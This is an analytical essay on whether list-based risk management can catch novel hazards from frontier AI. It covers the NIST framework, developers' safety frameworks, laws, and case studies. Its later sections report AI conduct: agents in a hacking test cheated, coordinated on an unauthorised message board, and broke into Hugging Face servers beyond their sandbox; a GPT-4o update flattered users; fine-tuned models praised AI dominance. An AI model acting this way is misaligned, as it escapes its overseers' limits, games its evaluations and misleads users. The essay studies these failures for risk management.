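# Can Enumerative Risk Management Catch Novel Hazards from Frontier AI?

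## How list-based risk management works and how it can miss a hazard

Risk management means finding out what could cause harm, judging how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reducing the risk to a level that the people responsible will accept. Banks, airlines, hospitals and nuclear operators mostly do this from a list. Staff write down what could go wrong, rate each entry, and put their money and attention into the highest-rated entries. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, do much the same. In published safety frameworks, which some laws now require, they name a small number of severe risks and test their models for them. This practice of measuring and controlling the items on a list drawn up beforehand is called enumerative risk management.

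Tests and safeguards are designed for the hazards on the list, so an unlisted hazard gets neither unless some other practice reveals it. This gap may be wider in AI than in other fields. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI-specific risk management standards predate frontier AI and cover narrow systems, which do a single kind of task. A program that sorts loan applications can go wrong in a limited number of ways, while a general-purpose model ends up with uses and tools its developer never considered or saw.

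### Hazard, risk and register

A hazard is a condition or property that can cause harm. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. For example, a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks is a hazard because it can help an intruder break in. The risk depends partly on who can use the model and how well the networks' owners defend them. If only ten vetted researchers have access, the risk may be slight. If the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, the risk would be far greater, though the hazard would be the same.

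Standards differ on what risk means. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. The choice of definition can shape the list, since a company that uses ISO 31000 may rank a lost contract above an injury to a stranger because the contract is among its objectives. Ziosi and colleagues prioritise Guide 51 for frontier AI.

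Older industries often put a number on the risk they will accept. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model performance that trigger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that such a threshold is only a proxy for risk, because it shows that harm is possible but often leaves out the circumstances that make it likely, such as who is trying to attack whom.

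A risk register is an organisation's record of its identified risks, with their ratings, controls and owners. The *Risk Register* entry in the online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines it as "a central record of current risks, and related information". A row for the network hazard might list the risk as a model helping an intruder enter a company's network, with moderate likelihood, high severity, refusal training and account monitoring as controls, and the head of security as owner.

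Organisations also use risk registers to allocate resources. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft written for NIST, Witte (2026) recommends that organisations combine departments' registers into one enterprise-wide risk profile. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), this lets executives compare technical risks with other kinds and divide money among them. A hazard missing from every register is left out of that comparison.

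### One hazard in the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, into 72 numbered subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome that an organisation should reach. Suppose a developer uses the framework while preparing to release a model that writes and runs software.

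In Map, the staff set out the model's intended purposes, users and settings (MAP 1.1) and decide how much risk the organisation will tolerate (MAP 1.5). They record a likelihood and a magnitude for each impact identified (MAP 5.1), drawing on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. A team that thinks only about paying programmers will list faulty code and leaked customer data, while a team that also reads security reports will add the intruder, a customer who wants help with a break-in. Ziosi and colleagues judge that most organisations do not systematically enumerate misuse scenarios, so many teams may never add the intruder. They also say that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for frontier models, whose abilities vary with the prompt, the tools and the other systems around them. When Map is complete,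 the developer should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

In the Measure function, staff turn the entries into tests. Under MEASURE 1.1 they choose methods and metrics, starting with the most significant risks. For the intruder, they might have the model attack practice networks, or measure uplift, the difference between how far people get with and without its help. There is no settled way to measure uplift. On 24 November 2026 NIST was still asking for public comment on a draft about the problem, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, from August, which contains a four-stage method for an organisation to build an assessment around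 its own testing objectives. Such an assessment can fit the intruder better than an off-the-shelf benchmark, but it still covers only what the organisation set out to look for.

In Manage, the developer decides whether the release should proceed (MANAGE 1.1) and ranks the documented risks by impact, likelihood and available resources (MANAGE 1.2). It plans a response to the high-priority risks, which can mean mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting them (MANAGE 1.3). To guard against the intruder, it might limit the strongest cyber abilities to customers whose identity it has checked. It then records the remaining risk (MANAGE 1.4) and makes specific people responsible for switching the model off if its behavior is inconsistent with its intended use (MANAGE 2.4).

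Govern applies throughout. Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk (GOVERN 2.3), and the organisation has practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information (GOVERN 4.3) and for collecting and weighing feedback from people outside the development team (GOVERN 5.1). These arrangements determine whether a security researcher who writes to the company about a break-in reaches someone able to change the register.

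NIST is revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. The White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST had published no revised version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text was still current. The agency has supplemented it with a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and, in April 2026, a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes.

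### Where the framework goes beyond the list

Much of the Core assumes that risks have already been listed. MEASURE 1.1 concerns the "AI risks enumerated during the map function", so it does not call for metrics for risks that nobody listed in Map. Its second half usefully has staff document the risks they will not or cannot measure, but they can do so only for risks they already have in mind. The phrase "as identified in the map function" appears in eight of the thirteen subcategories under MEASURE 2, including those on safety and security. In Manage, staff rank "documented AI risks" and plan responses to the risks that Map identified as high priority.

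Other parts go further. Under MEASURE 3.1, an organisation has people and methods in place to identify and track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks", even though MEASURE 3 as a whole is about tracking risks already identified. MEASURE 3.2 is a smaller step. It covers risks that are hard to assess with current techniques or have no metric yet, but someone must still have identified them. MANAGE 2.3 covers procedures for responding to and recovering from "a previously unknown risk when it is identified". Feedback from users and affected communities (MEASURE 3.3) and engagement over unanticipated impacts (MAP 5.2) let outsiders report what the staff did not think of.

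On paper, the framework is not purely enumerative, and NIST warns that its actions "do not constitute a checklist". It is less clear how much this helps in practice. NIST lets organisations choose among the subcategories, so a developer can adopt MEASURE 1.1, skip MEASURE 3.1 and still truthfully report that it uses the framework. The Core also describes outcomes without specifying how thoroughly a developer should look for risks, so a team might meet MEASURE 3.1 with either a full-time group that studies odd behaviour or a quarterly meeting.

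Lists can also miss hazards that appear before deployment. The factors that NIST gives as examples in MEASURE 3.1 are intended and actual performance "in deployed contexts", which means evidence from use. But the same model, working on a long task inside the developer's own test network, might break into a neighbouring machine because that is the quickest way to finish. The row about helping an intruder does not describe this, because there is no intruder. A test of uplift would not show it either, since it compares people with and without the model's help.

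*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives guidance for events of this kind. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and that compromise the operator's limits or security measures. Its ten voluntary practices run from preparation to public reporting. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitors themselves, shutting the activity down, and checking containment before any agent resumes work. An organisation that followed them would have concrete evidence for MANAGE 2.3. Little of this depends on knowing in advance what the agent will do.

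That suggests judging these practices by whether they catch hazards, which means noticing them early enough to prevent or limit serious harm. Nobody needs to have predicted or named the hazard. If a monitor flags strange traffic on the test network and an engineer stops the agent, the developer has caught the hazard, whether or not it was in the register. A correct prediction in a research paper that no one acts on does not count as catching a hazard, and neither does an investigation afterwards. If staff need six hours to notice odd activity and two more to stop it, they will prevent harm that takes a day to develop, but not harm that is complete after four hours.

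### Four ways to miss a hazard

Organisations miss hazards in four ways, and the remedies differ.

An unknown hazard is one that nobody had described. An unlisted hazard is one that somebody had described, perhaps in a paper or another company's incident report, but that was missing from the operating list, on which people base their tests and release decisions. An underrated hazard was on the list but rated too low. An unheeded hazard is one that people were warned about but did not act on.

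After a failure, a reviewer can sort the case with four questions.

1. Had anyone described the hazard before the event? The search should take in research papers, incident reports, internal messages and the experience of other industries. If it turns up nothing, the hazard was unknown.
2. Was the hazard on the operating list on the day of the decision? If somebody had described it and it was missing, it was unlisted. Entries added after the event do not count.
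3. How had the staff rated it, and on what evidence? If the evidence they had, or could easily have got, supported a higher rating, it was underrated.
4. Who warned whom, when, and what happened next? If a warning reached someone with the power to act and that person did nothing, the hazard was unheeded.

The fourth question is worth asking whatever the answers to the others, because the kinds of missed hazard overlap. Suppose a tester tells a manager that the model has begun to attack machines outside its task, and the manager never adds a row for this to the list. The hazard is then both unlisted and unheeded, and a better brainstorming session would not have helped, because the tester had already identified it.

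Two of the questions call for judgement. One difficulty is how specific a description has to be. "AI might do something harmful" covers nearly every failure of an AI system, so if it counted, almost no hazard would be unknown. A workable rule is to count a description if a reader could have used it to design a test or a safeguard before the event. The other is that an accident does not by itself prove that a rating was too low. A company with 200 hazards on its register, each correctly rated at one chance in a hundred per year, should expect about two to occur in an average year.

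Hindsight distorts this kind of review. People who know how a story ended tend to believe they could have foreseen it, and a reviewer who knows what went wrong also knows which words to search for. Thousands of old memos and speculative papers will often include one that seems to describe the accident. The reviewer then mistakes an unknown hazard for an unlisted or unheeded one, and blames somebody for ignoring a signal that nobody could have told apart from the noise at the time. Reviewers can reduce the distortion by using only documents dated before the event, deciding what will count as a description before they search, and finding out how many similar warnings from the same period came to nothing. If there were three hundred, the one that came true was much harder to heed than it looks now.

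### Risks that no single register shows

The four questions concern one organisation and its list. Systemic risk arises from links between organisations or systems, so assessing each one alone does not reveal it. (The EU's AI rules use the phrase differently, to mean large-scale risks from the most capable models.) NIST recognises that AI risks can be "systemic or localized" and can emerge from a system's interactions with other AI systems. But under its framework, each organisation still maps its own context and sets its own tolerance for risk.

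A hundred companies might all rely on the same AI model to watch their networks for intruders. Each lists a failure of the supplier in its risk register and has a contingency plan of the kind that GOVERN 6.2 covers. Each reasonably rates the failure as moderate, because it could call in outside specialists for a week. But one weakness in the model would blind all hundred companies on the same day, and there would not be enough specialists for all of them. Every register is accurate, yet none records that the other ninety-nine companies have the same dependency. Ziosi and colleagues find that organisations have no standard way to list their dependencies on one another's components when they set the scope of their risk management, and that this leaves blind spots where the components meet.

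The choice of baseline can have a similar effect. Many developers assess marginal risk, the difference a new model makes compared with a reference point, such as a competitor's model already on the market. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when baselines shift, total risk can climb undetected. Suppose each new release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, and every developer considers 10% acceptable. After eight releases the risk has more than doubled, even though all eight assessments were accurate.

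## What developers' safety frameworks say about risks not on their lists

NIST lets each organisation decide how hard to look for risks it has not listed. Frontier developers state their decisions in their safety frameworks, along with what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Twelve companies have published frameworks, as they promised to do at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024.

### Twelve frameworks scored

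*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Its 65 criteria come from an earlier proposal for adapting the practices of aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries to AI. They fall under four equally weighted headings: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the topic, 10% if it barely did, and up to 100% for exemplary detail. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency.

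Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately aspirational. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%.

All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on finding unknown risks, so none had a good example to copy. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which people probe a system for weaknesses, might reveal novel risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". No company described a process for discovering new categories of risk. Nine of the twelve monitored only two to four domains, such as cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Most did not explain why they left the others out. Cohere rejected radiological and nuclear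 risks and self-replicating models because it considered the research on them immature, a reason that would also exclude almost any newly described hazard.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company with good unwritten habits would score poorly. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but got no credit for it because its framework did not mention the practice and the work might have been a discontinued experiment. A company could also get credit for a promise it did not keep. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The researchers also did not judge the quality of promised processes, so a company could score well on capability thresholds that were far too high.

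The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and that reasonable people might disagree over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Such disagreement matters less for unknown risks, where every score meant that the company had written nothing or almost nothing. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

### How entry criteria shape the list

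Few companies explain how a risk gets onto their list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit. It has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these for each release the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. It tracks a capability if the risk meets five criteria:

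- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
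- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy would exist.

Each criterion excludes some risks. For example, a model that did moderate damage to many people over several years would fail the last criterion if a company could reverse the effects, no matter how large the total damage became.

"Measurable" is the criterion most likely to exclude a newly noticed hazard, because a new hazard seldom comes with a test. OpenAI has a second tier, Research Categories, for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. The five Research Categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (a model underperforming on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for these and may later make them Tracked Categories.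 A new hazard that cannot yet be measured can therefore still get research, but mostly not the release-by-release testing and thresholds of a Tracked Category.

The wait for a test could matter. If a company needs nine months to build a sound test for a new hazard and releases a model every two months, it will release four models before the test exists. A risk that is hard to measure also isn't necessarily small. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities down to the second tier partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

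The "plausible" criterion is the main barrier for a hazard that nobody has described, because no one can trace a causal pathway to a harm they have not thought of. Loosening the criteria would not help, because they can only be applied to hazards that someone has already identified.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework but dropped it from the second, arguing that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions and that the risks do not fit its criteria. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility, and noted that persuasion had not even become a Research Category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists the risk again as harmful manipulation,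 including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing models beforehand.

There is a good case for a short list. OpenAI set its bar high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Every category needs a threat model, tests, safeguards and people who understand the subject, and a company that tracked fifty would probably test most of them badly. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped requiring a comprehensive assessment every three months in 2024 because the pace had pushed teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones and better methods. These constraints justify limiting the number of risks that can block a release, but they are a much weaker reason not to look for others,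 since a search team does not need a full set of tests and safeguards for every idea it considers.

### What the current versions say about new risks

OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under that framework, the company updates its Tracked Categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information". For these updates, it draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. These are sensible sources, but the company sets no timetable for consulting them and does not say what counts as significant new information.

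The 2023 draft had gone further in one respect, with a clause on "unknown unknowns" in which OpenAI undertook to keep looking for categories of catastrophic risk it had not yet identified. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this as a passing mention that did not adequately account for such risks. Even so, outsiders could have asked OpenAI what its search had found, and the 2025 wording gives them less to ask about.

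OpenAI now regards its Preparedness Framework as too narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the framework.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on 2 December. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must state in each one "our criteria for determining which catastrophic risks (i.e., threat models) we assess". At a minimum, the reports cover four threats: models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, models that help expert teams make novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes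 settings, and automated research in key domains. The framework contains no procedure for finding new threats.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required more. Before concluding that a model was safely below a threshold, the company had to argue convincingly that it had evaluated every threat that posed a substantial amount of risk. The policy also included a watch list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, with cyber operations as the only entry. Version 3.4 has neither provision, and its thresholds have no separate row for cyber operations.

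Anthropic probably could not have met the old standard. In a footnote to the same policy, the company admitted that it did not understand persuasive AI well enough to include it. Collman and colleagues criticized this, since a company can hardly show that a risk is insubstantial while saying that it does not understand it. Dropping the promise may have been more honest, but it also removed a claim that critics could test. Anthropic has not entirely abandoned the practice. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient" and others about misalignment that the company has not detected. These claims are part of the assessment of misaligned AI, a hazard already on the list.

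Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. Stelling and colleagues found that, of the twelve companies, only Google DeepMind covered all four domains they looked for: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. The February 2025 version, which Collman and colleagues quote, derived its capability thresholds from "the main foreseeable paths through which a model could cause severe harm". With that method, the company can add risks as it comes to foresee them, which seems to be how manipulation was added, but it cannot add a risk that nobody foresees. Stelling and colleagues also marked the company down for vague commitments, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

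### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply, though following it is not conclusive evidence that they do. Under its Measure 2.1, developers must assess four named risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to list other large-scale risks, using model-independent information and analysing each risk's nature and sources, including the model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares this measure with companies' own frameworks.

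The second part is the strongest requirement in any of these documents to look beyond a fixed list. The result is still a list, and someone has to think of a risk before analysing it. But starting from what a model can do may turn up hazards that a team would miss by starting from familiar kinds of disaster.

So far there is little public sign that OpenAI's process for identifying risks finds any beyond those the Code lists. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as OpenAI's public summary of its framework under the Code, has the same four categories. Perhaps the process found nothing else, or perhaps "loss of control" is broad enough to cover most other candidates. Readers cannot tell, because OpenAI does not publish the risks it considered and rejected. Anyone judging such a process should ask for that list, with the reasons for each rejection, because it would help show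 whether the developer searched for other risks or only copied the Code's categories.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Other kinds of hazard fall outside the definition, however much harm they do.

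The penalty may also discourage developers from searching for unknown risks, because a promise to search would give the state something to enforce. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

Two more states will follow on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits should narrow the gap between written commitments and practice, but an auditor who only checks a company against its own framework will not notice a hazard that the framework leaves out.

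### Threats that nobody yet understands

Collman and colleagues think a framework should manage the threats developers understand, improve their understanding of the rest, and account for threats they do not yet understand. They compare this to crossing a minefield, where people have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid stepping on the ones they still cannot detect. The three researchers, writing for themselves and not for the institute, examined five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. Most attempted the first task and some touched on the second, but the third was largely absent.

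They propose estimating the total risk, including the part from unknown pathways, and stopping when it exceeds the expected benefits. They argue that a company that leaves out unknown risks is in effect assuming that they are small enough to ignore. They also cite the petroleum industry, which often separates risks that the organisation has formally documented from those it has not, including any that an employee knew about. Investigators of accidents and near misses then try to move risks from the second group to the first.

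The description of the frameworks holds up well. SaferAI reached much the same finding using a different method and covering more companies. Anthropic has since removed its promise to show that it had missed no substantial threat, so the criticism is more apt now than when it was written. But the claim that no company adequately accounts for tests that miss a dangerous capability is too strong. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if the company could not show otherwise. OpenAI reports doing the same when it could not rule out that a model had crossed one. Both companies give themselves a margin for error on listed risks, but neither has an equivalent rule for unlisted ones.

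The demand for a number is harder to defend. No developer has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of an unforeseen one, and staff who want to release a model could choose a guess that permits it. Collman and colleagues reply that good engineering practice includes quantifying uncertainty even when the number is a guess, and that publishing the number lets others dispute it. Their reply is fair if outsiders can see the reasoning and someone has the power to stop the release. Otherwise, a made-up figure could make a weak decision seem better justified than it is.

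They also warn that covering 99% of the ways a system can fail may give only a 1% rate of successful defence. This is true against an opponent who searches for gaps, as a hacker does, and it may be true of a capable model that training has pushed to exploit loopholes. But when accidents happen at random, covering 99% of the likely causes prevents about 99% of the harm. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much models behave like opponents.

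A developer can also partly address the third task without estimating anything, by limiting what a model can reach and monitoring what it does. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for model-written code and monitors training runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI announced these measures the month after the Hugging Face break-in.

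## Checking surprising AI failures against the lists in force

OpenAI's safety framework was in force when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in is a test of the framework. A reviewer can check three surprises from 2025 in the same way: an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, people's emotional dependence on chatbots, and the discovery that training a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave more broadly.

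The four questions for sorting a missed hazard apply to each case, as do two more: whether any test covered the hazard, and who noticed it first. A fifth case, AI models' growing skill at hacking, is included for comparison because that hazard was on the list and OpenAI caught it.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they seemed to want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

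In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. In a second account on 2 May, it explained that it had combined several changes, including a new reward signal (a score that steers the model during training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

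Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was ten days old at the time, and none of its three Tracked Categories covers flattery. The closest candidate was persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had just dropped that category, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk on it. Keeping persuasion would probably have made little difference, because a persuasion test measures whether a model can change people's minds, while a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what they already think.

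For an ordinary update, the relevant list was the set of checks staff ran before release. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and included safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, but none tested for sycophancy. Yet the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Somebody could easily have designed a test from that, so the hazard counts as unlisted.

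OpenAI also A/B tested the update by giving it to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the new model liked it. This is a poor way to detect sycophancy because people often enjoy being flattered, so a more sycophantic model may well do better on the test.

Some expert testers who tried the model before launch said it "felt" slightly off. The update had good scores, and OpenAI released it despite these few people's impressions. The company later called this the wrong decision.

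The hazard was mainly unlisted. It was also partly unheeded, since the testers' warning reached people who could have stopped the release, and staff might have taken it more seriously. But the warning was weak. The testers were concerned about the model's tone and style and did not name sycophancy, and nobody could have built a test from "slightly off". OpenAI also does not report how often testers had made similar remarks about earlier updates that turned out well. If they did so every time, the remark gave the decision-makers very little information.

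OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Emotional dependence has no single date, because it builds up in different people over weeks or months. The GPT-4o update is still a useful date for checking the list, partly because OpenAI named emotional over-reliance among the concerns the update raised.

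OpenAI had known about this hazard since at least August 2024, when its system card for GPT-4o (a report on the model's safety testing) described early testers talking to the model as though they had formed a bond with it, and warned that users might come to need less human contact. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research that included a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Participants who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and more dependence on it. The researchers did not control how much each person used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a user's post on OpenAI's community forum, put the company's explanation of the update next to links to these studies.

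OpenAI had research projects on emotional reliance in April 2025, but it acknowledged that their results were not yet part of its pre-release checks. It also wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. Emotional reliance was an unlisted hazard in that one part of the organisation was studying it while another approved releases without testing for it.

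The Preparedness Framework would not have filled the gap. Dependence develops slowly and can usually be remedied, so it does not meet the framework's criterion that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. Usage figures would not have helped much either, because someone who depends on a chatbot comes back every day, which looks like success on a chart of user activity.

In October 2025, fourteen months after the system card, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported that month.

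How much harm the delay did is unclear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which summarises the sycophancy episode for policymakers, was prompted by a newspaper article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Such stories show that serious harm is possible, but they don't show how common it is or how many of those people would have had a crisis anyway.

### Emergent misalignment

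In February 2025, Betley and colleagues published an experiment that surprised many researchers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (gave the finished model extra training) on thousands of examples of code with security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or people. When the researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised the idea of AI ruling over humans or gave dangerous advice. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

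Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, define emergent misalignment as narrow fine-tuning that leads to broad, though uneven, misalignment. Others have since produced it with different training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) tested three models trained narrowly on medicine, finance or sport. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its training subject, eight times per question. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned.

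Turner and colleagues, who followed up the finding later in 2025, reported that a survey of experts before publication had shown it to be highly unexpected. This is better evidence than most cases offer, because the experts gave their views before they knew the result. It does not prove that the hazard was unknown, since one obscure paper describing it would make it unlisted instead, even if none of the experts had read that paper. But nobody seems to have produced such a paper, so "unknown" is the best available classification.

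No developer's list would have led anyone to run this experiment. OpenAI's framework at the time tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. A company preparing to sell fine-tuning might have checked whether customers could use it to remove a model's safeguards, but that is a test for deliberate misuse. Here, a customer could have changed the model's general behaviour by accident, by training it on bad code. Betley and colleagues noticed the change because they asked the code-trained model about other subjects.

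Researchers disagree about how serious the hazard is. *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, reports an experiment that trained two models on harmless but odd data, one set expressing unusual aesthetic preferences and the other a taste for toilet humour. An AI judge marked 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned, about the same as the 4% that other researchers had reported after training a model on deliberately flawed code. One reading is that the effect is weaker evidence of "evil" generalisation than it first seemed, and that some of it comes from the way the judge scores strange answers.

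For someone running a risk process, though, the result may be more worrying than the original, because checking the training data for harmful content would not catch the problem. The rates also vary widely with the model and the data, so a 30% rate in one experiment is not directly comparable with a 5% rate in another.

Unlike the other cases, this one is not known to have harmed anyone. Researchers found the hazard in an experiment and published the result, which is about the best outcome for a previously unknown hazard.

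### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that it never meant to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each working on its own task, and meant them to have no access to the internet or contact with each other.

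OpenAI invited staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. In its running updates on the incident, OpenAI (2026) also reported four affected accounts on other services.

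Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed that the scoring system would also check how they got it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI's statement of 21 July described them as trying to steal solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

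METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that the text notes any removal important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The investigators did not check OpenAI's account, which is the only source for much of what follows about warnings.

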